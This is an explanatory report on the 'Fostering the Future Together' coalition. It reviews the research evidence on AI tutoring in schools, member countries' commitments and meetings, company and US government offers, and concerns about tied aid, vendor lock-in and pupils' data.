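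Some evidence points in the other direction. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review for Stanford University's SCALE initiative, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI tools can make learning easier and more pleasant "at the expense of deeper thinking". They thought tools that encourage independent reasoning were more likely to produce lasting learning. The outcome therefore depends on how a tutor is designed, and cannot be predicted from its being patient, personal and always available.

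### What the reviews add

Fesler and colleagues searched more than 800 papers and found only 20 that could convincingly show cause and effect. None of the 20 was a high-quality study of pupils in American schools. By November 2026, the updated edition of the review, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), had raised the count from 20 to 52, including five new studies of pupils in American schools. Meltzer (2026) wrote in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know* that the research shows limited benefits for students and clearer ones for teachers, who save time and can give better feedback.

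Averages across many studies need particular care. Contractor and Reyes calculated an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations from 14 other experiments that tested people without AI. In programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found an average gain of 0.14 standard deviations across ten studies, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be negative. Some of those studies let students use AI during the test, so they measured how well students perform with help. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports on a review that found serious flaws in the large syntheses most favourable to AI.

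Much of the research also used models that are now old.

| Trial | Time spent with AI | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, Türkiye | Four sessions | GPT-4 |
| Kestin and colleagues, United States | One lesson per student | GPT-4 |
| De Simone and colleagues, Nigeria | Six weeks | Copilot, using GPT-4 |
| Contractor and Reyes, United States | Up to 35 minutes | Mostly GPT-4o |
| Google, Sierra Leone | Eight weeks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro |
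| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | University terms | Many tools designed by instructors |

Newer models make fewer mistakes and can probably explain things better, so a well-designed tutor may now do more good than these results suggest. But they are also better at doing pupils' homework, and the harm in Türkiye came from pupils getting answers without working them out. A more capable model does not remove the temptation to do that. Google, which has an interest in promoting better models, wrote that strong gains for pupils who start behind will not "come for free" from improvements in accuracy, explanation or personalisation.

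### Young children, years of use and robots

Most people in these trials were teenagers or adults. Chris Agnew, one of the Stanford reviewers, said in Getting Down to Facts' *Q&A* that there was very little research on AI in early childhood. Results from older pupils may not apply to a six-year-old, who cannot read long explanations and is less likely to notice a wrong answer. Fesler and colleagues also found that researchers had largely neglected the effects on children's social and emotional development, which would matter a great deal if an AI tutor were a child's daily companion at home.

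Long-term use is another gap in the research. Six or eight weeks is too short to find out whether pupils lose interest, come to depend on the tool or gradually get better at studying. Even Li and colleagues saw few classes use their tools for a second or third time. One longer school trial, *One Click Away*, covers two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils used Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, during daily remedial maths sessions. The software was set to coach them instead of giving answers.

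In the trials described here, pupils worked with software on computers, tablets or phones, often beside a classmate and with a teacher nearby. None of the trials used a humanoid robot. The gains in Nigeria and Sierra Leone are evidence for software used in this way, but they provide very little evidence about how a child would learn alone at home with an adult-sized robot.

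## What did the member countries commit to, and what have they done?

Most of the commitments members have made public describe programmes their governments were already running. The clearest new actions came in November 2026, when Poland and Saint Kitts and Nevis each held a meeting linked to the coalition.

### What counted as a commitment

The rules published by the White House accept existing work as a commitment, so a first spouse could describe last year's school laptop scheme without promising anything new. This was realistic for people with no authority over schools. But it makes the coalition's influence hard to judge, since education ministries would probably have done the same work anyway.

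The White House also said that members could share their commitments "in writing or publicly". Read literally, this would let a country send a statement to Washington without publishing it, although the same page refers to "public commitments". The White House does not seem to have published the statements as a collection, so checking them means finding each country's own account.

Its examples of suitable policies were also very broad. They included "virtual learning tools" and "child online safety protocols", with no indication of how many children a policy should reach, so a member could offer virtual lessons to one school or to every school in the country.

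Estonia's AI Leap is a better example of a promise outsiders can check, because the Estonian president gave approximate numbers of pupils and teachers and said when the programme would start. But he announced it seven months before Melania Trump launched the coalition.

### No common targets

The summit seems to have ended without a joint declaration, shared targets or a timetable for reporting progress. The White House had promised only that the roundtable would "set the stage for ongoing Coalition action".

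A joint declaration from first spouses would have let people compare members' progress, though it would not have been binding either. It would also have been difficult to write, because the speakers had such different priorities. They made separate statements, so they did not have to settle these differences.

The coalition's next large gathering was a luncheon in New York on 22 September 2026 (Medina, 2026, *U.S. First Lady Melania Trump Hosts “Fostering the Future Together” Luncheon*). The IANS report on the luncheon covers new members, company partnerships and future meetings, but does not mention any results from the commitments made in March.

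### Commitments from seven countries

At least seven members have described a policy or plan specific enough to follow up.

| Country | What its representative described or promised | When | Was it new? | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Mriia, the national education platform | March | No | A quarter of educational institutions had joined by March |
| Belize | Education ministry programmes to widen digital access | March | No | No further step announced by Rossana Briceño's office |
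| Bangladesh | Free education and AI tools up to postgraduate level | March | No, described as work in progress | Outcome unclear |
| United Arab Emirates | AI as a subject in public schools | March | No | First school year completed |
| Poland | A meeting of first ladies in Poland | September | Yes | Held in Warsaw on 18 and 19 November |
| Philippines | A coalition event around the ASEAN summit | September | Yes | Planning meeting held; event unconfirmed |
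| Saint Kitts and Nevis | A Caribbean summit | September | Yes | Held on 13 November |

No country in the table used the coalition to announce a new school programme with its own budget and deadline. The four statements from March covered what schools or pupils would receive, but none was new. The three new promises, made in September, were to hold meetings.

Belize is fairly typical. Besides describing existing programmes, Briceño exchanged best practices with other first spouses and explored "opportunities for meaningful collaboration", according to the office of the Special Envoy for the Development of Families & Children. This fits the White House's rules, but it gives Belizeans no new commitment to hold their government to.

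Describing existing work can still be useful. Ukraine has learned a lot about keeping lessons going during a war, and a country planning its own platform could avoid some mistakes by asking how Ukraine's Mriia platform works. The benefit would come later, when another ministry copied or adapted something it first heard about in Washington. So far, no member seems to have publicly credited the summit with such a change in its schools.

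South Korea's commitment is part of its 2025 agreement with the United States, so it has a firmer basis than a speech. But the agreement does not make clear how many children should benefit, or by when.

### What members did with the suggested next steps

Regional meetings are the most visible way members have followed up on the next steps Melania Trump suggested in her March speeches. The Warsaw meeting also fits her idea of working with neighbours, since the organisers invited Lithuania's first lady. Most of the partnerships announced so far involve technology companies.

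In October, Liza Araneta-Marcos met in Manila with government agencies and the Child Protection Network, a charity that supports hospital units for abused children. The meeting may be the nearest thing to the committee she proposed. She said the aim was to find ways of working together. Ayeng quoted her as saying that "we're now turning the conversation into action", but she did not announce a permanent body.

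There is little sign yet of the research or child protection laws that Melania Trump also suggested. France's social media bill was already before parliament when the summit met, so the coalition cannot take credit for it. A joint study could help fill the gaps in research on young children and long-term use. Because the members have very different school systems, they could learn a lot by testing the same tool in several countries. But they would need money and a research team, and the coalition's rules provide neither.

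### From 45 countries to 60

The coalition kept growing after the summit. Melania Trump announced 57 members in September. In a video message played in Warsaw on 19 November, she said that 60 states had formally joined, according to *Melania Trump o zaangażowaniu Polski na rzecz dzieci* (2026), a report in the Polish Catholic daily Nasz Dziennik.

That is 12 more than the 45 countries the White House counted in March, but the March figure was for countries at the summit, while the later ones are for members. South Korea, for example, had joined by then but apparently did not attend. The number of countries that joined between March and September could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than 12.

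They are also hard to name, because the White House does not seem to have published a full list with dates. The best clue is the guest list for the September luncheon. According to IANS, Melania Trump welcomed representatives of Britain, Canada, the Philippines and Türkiye, none of which she had greeted in March.

The Philippines is the country most likely to have joined after the summit, because its first lady agreed to host a coalition event. Britain, Canada and Türkiye probably joined too, although their attendance at a lunch does not prove it. Canada and Türkiye also sent leaders' spouses to the 2025 launch, so they could have joined before March and missed the summit.

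In March, France was the only G20 country that Melania Trump greeted. Britain, Canada, South Korea and Türkiye, which are also in the G20, were all represented in New York. If all four are active members, the coalition has become much less dependent on small countries. China and India were not among the guests IANS named.

### A Caribbean summit in Saint Kitts

Two of the four meetings planned for late 2026 took place within ten days of 10 November, when the White House promoted them as "major international gatherings".

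Diani Prince-Drew, the wife of the prime minister of Saint Kitts and Nevis, opened the first meeting on 13 November at the St. Kitts Marriott Resort. She had described her aims in September at a New York panel organised by Concordia, a non-profit that brings governments and companies together. In Concordia's summary of the panel, *Fostering the Future Together* (2026), she says her country is the smallest in the Western Hemisphere and is "simply looking for partnership", not a handout. She also wanted students and civil society groups to take part in the Caribbean meeting.

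SKNIS, the government's information service, reported on the opening in *Mrs. Prince-Drew calls for greater investment in digital education and innovation* (2026). Prince-Drew argued that technology could help small island states overcome limited resources, small markets and their distance from one another. But she said devices for children were not enough, because schools also needed reliable internet, suitable buildings and trained teachers. In March, Briceño had made a similar argument about digital literacy.

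Prince-Drew then said her own country had brought back a programme that provides one laptop per pupil, supplied tablets and other digital materials, and invested in technical and vocational education. She also praised local young people, citing the national robotics association, which had led the development of a digital health record, and students from a college AI club, who had won regional recognition for using AI to teach people about money.

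These examples show that a country of around 50,000 people can do more than buy foreign products. Prince-Drew presented them all as the country's own work, but SKNIS did not report whether the coalition had contributed, how many pupils had received laptops or what the programme cost.

The one-day summit brought together regional leaders, teachers, technology experts and development organisations, according to SKNIS, which did not name the other countries. Prince-Drew hoped that the discussions would lead to "practical commitments and collaborative action". SKNIS issued its report the same day and covered only the opening, so it is unclear whether the participants agreed on anything.

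### Was there a meeting in Manila?

The Philippine event was supposed to coincide with the ASEAN summit, which President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. opened on 15 November (Flores, 2026, *President Marcos urges Asean unity amid global challenges*). His wife had a good opportunity to promote the coalition, because other leaders' spouses were in the country.

She is known to have organised a cultural programme for the spouses of ASEAN and other leaders. In *Filipino heritage takes center stage* (Ayeng, 2026), the Daily Tribune described it as a showcase of Filipino crafts, fashion, music and food. She may have discussed children and technology with the spouses there or at a separate meeting, but it is unclear whether the coalition event took place.

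The October planning meeting is therefore the strongest evidence of Philippine activity. It focused more on child protection than on AI tutoring. Araneta-Marcos wanted children to have more opportunities to learn and grow and, "most importantly, stay safe in today's digital world".

### The Warsaw conference

Marta Nawrocka's meeting is the best documented of the four. In September she announced that she would invite the wives of European presidents and Melania Trump to Poland in the autumn, according to wPolityce.pl's *Szczyt pierwszych dam w Polsce! "Na pewno zaproszę Melanię Trump"* (2026). The meeting, a conference called "Their future. Our responsibility", took place at the Presidential Palace in Warsaw on 18 and 19 November.

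Adam Andruszkiewicz, a deputy head of the president's office, said the conference carried out declarations made during Nawrocka's visit to the United States in March. This is the clearest case of a member linking a later action to the summit. Nasz Dziennik's *Ich przyszłość. Nasza odpowiedzialność* (2026) described a day of expert discussions followed by an international roundtable. The organisers expected guests including Diana Nausėdienė of Lithuania and Mirabela Grădinaru of Romania, who had both attended the Washington summit, and Charity Wallace, the US special envoy.

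Melania Trump took part by video. She called Poland's commitment to the next generation inspiring and praised Europe's history of innovation, from early universities such as Kraków's to the Industrial Revolution. She urged the other countries' representatives to draw on that heritage to support the coalition.

The hosts were more concerned with danger. In March, Nawrocka had told the White House roundtable that children's safety online must be a foundation and not an optional extra, according to TVP Info. Nasz Dziennik's *Bezpieczeństwo dzieci w przestrzeni cyfrowej* (2026) reports that in Warsaw she warned about disinformation, manipulation, online hate and fake recordings. She said parents needed to know whom their children talked to online and how those relationships made them feel. Safety was the main subject of the programme, which also covered the opportunities offered by new teaching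 tools. In Washington, one panel in four was about safety.

Nawrocka said that protecting children would take cooperation between parents, teachers, online creators, public institutions and technology companies. But she said that parents have the main responsibility for raising children, and that it must not pass to the state and its officials. Her position is closer to Ferguson's at the working session than to the French plan to ban younger teenagers from social media.

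The conference had more practical weight than a meeting of first spouses alone because Polish officials attended who can investigate, regulate or propose changes to the law, which Nawrocka cannot do herself. They included the ombudsman for children, the heads of the audit office and broadcasting council, the chair of the parliamentary committee on digital affairs and a senior officer from the police cybercrime bureau.

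Before the conference, Andruszkiewicz said its purpose was to work out "concrete solutions" for protecting children, according to Nasz Dziennik's *KPRP* (2026). He invited the government and parliament, and his colleagues asked politicians to keep the issue out of their current disputes. A Polish president can propose bills, but parliament has to pass them, so any new law would need support from other parties.

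Nasz Dziennik's report from the second day mentions no such law or joint declaration. The most specific project it describes is "Hejt OFF", in which Nawrocka's foundation teaches people to recognise and counter verbal abuse. Nawrocka said that one conference would not solve every problem but could be another step, and she thanked Melania Trump for an initiative that lets presidents' wives draw attention to important causes.

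### Miami

The fourth meeting was still to come, on 8 December. Melania Trump also planned to hold her own meeting with world leaders during the G20 summit in Miami to discuss how to widen children's access to education and AI, according to Life.ru's *Мелания Трамп организует отдельную встречу на саммите G20* (2026), which cited Fox News. The Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Меланія Трамп представить світовим лідерам на саміті G20 власну ініціативу* that she would present the coalition to G20 leaders.

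It is unclear whether "leaders" here means presidents and prime ministers or mainly their spouses. This matters because spouses, unlike presidents and prime ministers, cannot direct an education ministry.

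## What have technology companies and the US government provided?

The coalition's main attraction for many members is cheap or free technology from American companies. By December 2026, Intel and Google had announced teacher training, computers and a grant, and the US Department of Labor had invited bids for about $15 million in funding to run related projects abroad. Much less is known about what has reached schools.

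### What does "very low cost" mean?

The White House told prospective members that companies would offer their tools free or at very low prices, but it described the tools only by type. It listed tutoring, coaching and language products, educational content platforms, online safety tools, and software that fits into existing classroom systems. It also wanted partners that make devices or supply computing power for AI.

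Fostering the Future Together does not seem to have published product names, prices, the number of accounts each country could have or how long a free offer would last. A ministry needs those details to plan a budget. For example, an AI tutor at $2 per pupil per month would cost a country with a million pupils $24 million a year.

The "no cost" offer is also less generous than it sounds, because Google, Microsoft and Adobe all gave schools free versions of some products before the coalition existed. Unless companies offer members something better, joining gives a country little that its schools could not already get. Even with good free software, a government still has to pay for devices, electricity, internet access and the time teachers spend learning to use it.

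### The announcements of September 2026

The most detailed offers came out in New York on 21 September, the day before Melania Trump's luncheon. Concordia summarised them after its panel with Charity Wallace, Diani Prince-Drew and representatives of Intel and Google.

Intel announced commitments in Egypt, Ghana, Israel, Kenya, Malaysia, Panama, Poland, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It said it wanted students to create technology as well as consume it. Concordia gave specific plans only for Panama. Intel is training 50,000 teachers there, probably close to the country's whole teaching force, in applied AI. It is also providing "AI PCs", computers that can run some AI models without sending requests to a data centre.

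It is not clear how long the Panamanian training lasts, who pays for the computers or how many schools will get them. Training a teacher could mean an hour-long video or a year of coaching, so the number of teachers is, on its own, a poor measure of what classrooms will gain.

Intel's choice of ten countries is also a little surprising for a programme about access. It includes Israel, South Korea, Poland and the Emirates, which can afford to buy their own computers, but none of the poorest countries Melania Trump greeted in March, such as Burundi, Malawi and Sierra Leone.

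Google announced $4 million for Digital Promise, an American education charity, to offer free AI training to educators around the world. The world has more than 80 million teachers, so this comes to about five cents each. The money could pay for a good online course with translations, but not for much in-person training.

Google also described an AI "patient tutor" that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. This sounds like the Guided Learning mode Google tested in Sierra Leone, which would make it one of the few company offers tested in a randomised trial. But Google released Guided Learning in August 2025, before the coalition's launch. Other projects its representative mentioned, including investments in rural community colleges and apprenticeships for electricians and plumbers, have little to do with children in member countries.

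On 30 September, the White House put the partners' combined commitments at more than $23 million, according to Sina Finance, a Chinese financial news service that reported on an emailed statement. The money was meant to give children around the world educational support, learning tools and technical guidance. Divided equally among the 57 countries that were members at the time, it would be about $400,000 each.

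The total may include donated products as well as cash. Companies often value these products at their normal price, although giving away another software account costs them very little. For comparison, Google's *Putting educators at the center of AI learning* reports that Google.org, the company's charitable arm, gave more than $200 million in funding (about $40 million a year) and a further $600 million in kind in the Asia-Pacific region over five years.

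### Six, nine or more than 30 partners?

Three different counts of the coalition's partners appeared in the same week. They refer to different groups:

- Concordia counted more than 30 private-sector partners in all.
- Nine of these made announcements at an event on 21 September. The announcements involved more than 20 countries.
- Melania Trump named six new partners at her gathering on 22 September. IANS listed them as Adobe, Amazon, Google, Intel, Starlink and Zoom.

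Three of the six companies described as new, Adobe, Google and Zoom, were already among those the White House named in March. They may have signed a more formal partnership in September. If Amazon, Intel and Starlink were the only newcomers, adding them to the 28 organisations at the summit would make 31, which fits Concordia's figure. This is a guess, because the White House named only eight of the 28.

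Google and Intel were probably among both the nine and the six, but Concordia did not name the others. Tim Cook of Apple and Enrique Lores, PayPal's chief executive, attended the gathering on 22 September but were not on the list of new partners.

### Offers that predate the coalition

Several partners had been doing similar work for years, so their projects in member countries are not necessarily a result of the coalition.

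| Offer | Intended for | When |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's online teacher training | More than 1.5 million teachers in 15 countries | 2007 |
| Intel's AI for Youth | More than 100,000 students in 10 countries | By 2020 |
| Zoom's $5 million over three years | US schools | September 2025 |
| Intel's training in applied AI | 50,000 teachers in Panama | September 2026 |
| Google's $4 million for Digital Promise | Educators worldwide | September 2026 |

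The oldest of these is Intel's promise to help teachers use technology in their lessons, which former president Bill Clinton announced in New York at the Clinton Global Initiative, his forum for public pledges. By 2020, Intel was supplying AI lessons to secondary and vocational students. Intel's *2021-22 Corporate Responsibility Report* describes AI programmes in Polish agricultural schools and in Israel's formal education system. Both countries are among the ten in Intel's 2026 announcement, and the new work there may partly extend the earlier programmes.

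In July 2025, 68 businesses and non-profits, including Microsoft and OpenAI, also signed a White House pledge to support AI teaching in American schools, according to Education Week (2025). They could contribute funding, lessons, technology, expertise or some combination of these, so a company could fulfil the pledge without spending much.

More specific offers followed that September. The White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* (2025) lists a $5 million commitment from Zoom. Campus Technology's *Microsoft, Amazon Announce New Commitments to Support Presidential AI Challenge* (2025) reported that both companies made new commitments on AI education and skills at a meeting Melania Trump hosted on 4 September. She launched the coalition less than three weeks later. She was already working with some of its future partners, but these earlier offers were for Americans.

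Google has also continued its separate US funding, announcing grants in June for three education organisations (Google, 2026). One of them, aiEDU, helps school districts with many disadvantaged pupils plan for AI.

### The Labor Department's funding call

The clearest example of public money for the coalition's aims comes from the Bureau of International Labor Affairs (ILAB), the part of the US Department of Labor that funds projects against child labour abroad. In August 2026 it invited funding applications under the title "Fostering the Future Together: Empowering Youth for a Safe Digital World". In a spending law that February, Congress had given ILAB the power to award such money, which the first lady's office cannot do.

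ILAB expects to support five projects, each in a different country, for up to 27 months. The Department of Labor's funding announcement allows up to $3 million per project, and Grants.gov lists a minimum of $2 million. A project that received $3 million over 27 months would have about $111,000 a month for all its expenses, including staff, training and technology. If it reached 5,000 children, that would be about $22 a month per child.

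Sixteen coalition members are eligible:

- **Africa:** Kenya, Uganda, Malawi, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire, Sierra Leone, Gambia, Equatorial Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo;
- **Asia:** Bangladesh and Uzbekistan;
- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Panama and Paraguay.

Melania Trump did not greet Côte d'Ivoire, Uganda or Uzbekistan in March, so this list also helps to identify members. ILAB expects to choose at least one country from each region, so Bangladesh and Uzbekistan probably have a better chance than most of the African countries. Ghana, Kenya and Panama could benefit from both an ILAB project and Intel's commitments.

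### Why a child labour office is paying for EdTech

ILAB reasons that people use digital platforms to recruit and exploit children, and that children without good schooling have fewer safe routes into work. Each project must encourage children who are too young to work, but at high risk of doing so, to join or stay in EdTech programmes. It must arrange safe apprenticeships and digital skills training for older teenagers. It must also teach parents, teachers and children about online safety, and help governments enforce their child labour laws.

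$111,000 a month is not much money for that amount of work. The schooling part also has a weakness, because many families send children to work when they need the income, and a good learning app does not replace those wages. An apprenticeship might eventually give an older sibling a better-paid job, though.

Applicants must build on their country's commitment to the coalition, which gives the commitments a practical use even where a first spouse only described existing policies. Applicants therefore need to know what their country promised, which is harder because the White House has not published the commitments together.

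Every application needs a letter of support from the office of the country's first spouse or "an appropriate designee", such as the foreign or labour ministry. ILAB can reject an application that lacks this letter without judging its merits. Foreign governments cannot apply themselves, so the letter is their main way to influence who gets the money. The requirement should help to avoid projects that a ministry would refuse to work with. But a charity that has criticised its government over child labour may struggle to get a letter, even if it knows the problem best.

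The timetable probably favoured well-connected organisations too. ILAB welcomed local and faith-based groups and did not require experience with US grants. But applicants had only 30 days, from 11 August to 10 September, to get the letter and write a proposal in English of up to 50 pages. They also had to register with the US government and supply three years of financial statements.

ILAB planned to choose the winners between 30 September and 31 December 2026, but warned that decisions could come later. Grants.gov lists no recipients, and it is unclear whether ILAB has made any awards. A project starting at the end of December could run until March 2029, two months after the next president takes office.

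### The SI Challenge

The US government also has a separate programme, the Presidential SI Challenge for 2027, which is easy to confuse with the coalition's work. It appears to succeed the Presidential AI Challenge, the national student competition that Melania Trump helped launch in 2025. In November, Giella described the new challenge as a way to encourage American students to use "super intelligence" to solve pressing problems in their communities.

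The new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which made "super intelligence", or SI, the government's official term for artificial intelligence. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but in the competition's title the term covers the ordinary AI tools a school pupil might use.

The competition is for students in the United States and offers nothing to the coalition's other members.

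### Is the coalition a way to sell American technology?

Melania Trump was open about the commercial purpose when she addressed the roundtable in March. She told her guests that "although academia is interesting, business is compelling", and urged them to bring companies and governments together. According to the White House, she said that technology spreads when companies invent it, governments provide "scale" and capital markets pay for distribution. A national school system is well suited to providing scale because one contract can bring in millions of pupils.

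She also said that educating American children in technology would expand the US economy, attract foreign investment and put the country "in control" of intellectual property. Those remarks were about American pupils, so they do not prove the critics' claim that she regards foreign schools mainly as customers. But in September she told the coalition's members that together they could "open doors, move markets, shape policy", which comes closer to supporting that claim.

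The industry has been enthusiastic. NetChoice, a trade association for large internet companies that is best known for suing to block state laws on children's use of social media, took part in the March summit. In *Fostering the Future by Equipping American Students with AI Tools*, NetChoice praised the coalition for "fundamentally redefining" how countries prepare young people for AI. Given its lawsuits, NetChoice probably did not expect the summit to produce strict rules for its members.

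ILAB's funding call is the strongest support for the objection, because it puts the government's preference for American products in writing. The apprenticeship part of each project must include "the introduction of America EdTech tools and training". Aid that has to be spent on the donor's products is called tied aid, and it can leave the recipient with products that are more expensive or less suitable than local ones. ILAB's version is fairly mild, because it does not say that the EdTech for younger children must be American, and most of a project's budget could be spent on people rather than software.

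Applicants must also explain how their work abroad will lead to "an increase in American jobs and wage growth", and how they will measure this increase. ILAB argues that child labour makes foreign goods artificially cheap, so reducing it helps American workers compete. This is plausible for a whole industry, but the effect of one project in, say, Malawi on American wages would be far too small to detect.

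The scoring suggests that ILAB cares about more than benefits to the United States, since the analysis of those benefits is worth five of the 80 points for project design. Innovation is also worth five, and ILAB suggests using AI or blockchain, the latter being one of the technologies that had dropped out of the coalition's public programme. A review of the evidence behind the project is worth only two points, which is more worrying because the research on EdTech is so mixed.

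Still, a company can make money from a product that also helps children. The pupils in Nigeria and Sierra Leone who improved with AI were using tools from Microsoft and Google, and few poorer countries could have built such tools themselves. Selling to schools also gives companies a reason to support local languages and curricula. Prince-Drew's request for "partnership" instead of a handout suggests at least some members see the arrangement as a fair exchange.

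The deal could therefore be good for a poorer country, provided the tool works in its schools and the ministry can afford it after the introductory offer ends. Those terms, most of which are still private, matter more than the companies' motives.

### What happens when the free period ends?

A school that starts with a free product can find it hard to switch to another. Teachers prepare lessons in it, pupils' work and records build up there, and everyone learns how to use it. If the company later raises the price, the school has to pay or redo much of this work.

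Training can add to the problem. Google is offering free training in Gemini, its own AI model, to all six million school and university teachers in the United States, according to Phillips in *Our commitment to make AI training available*. Teachers who learn only Gemini's menus and settings will be less keen to switch to another chatbot, though most of the skill of writing good questions would carry over. It is unclear whether the courses Google is funding through Digital Promise will cover other companies' tools.

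Hardware creates a different kind of dependence. Schools usually have to replace laptops after about five years, so Panama will face a large bill for new machines if it wants to keep using AI PCs. Starlink's equipment is of little use without a subscription. A ministry could reduce these risks by agreeing on future prices at the start, testing at least two products and insisting that schools can take their records to another supplier.

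Pupils' data needs similar care. An AI tutor may record a child's mistakes, reading level, questions and moods over several years. A company could use this to improve the child's lessons, but also to train its models or develop other products. US rules on children's privacy might not protect a pupil in Ghana or Panama, and a small national regulator may struggle to investigate a company in California.

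According to Concordia, the computers Intel is providing in Panama keep student data secure on the device. This is an advantage when the AI runs on the computer itself, which also helps schools with poor internet connections. It does not protect what a pupil types into an online chatbot, and a stolen laptop could still expose any unencrypted data stored on it. Teachers may be tempted to use online chatbots because they are usually more capable.

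The White House's rules for the coalition set no common standard for pupils' data. Each ministry has to negotiate its own terms, often with a company worth many times its country's GDP.
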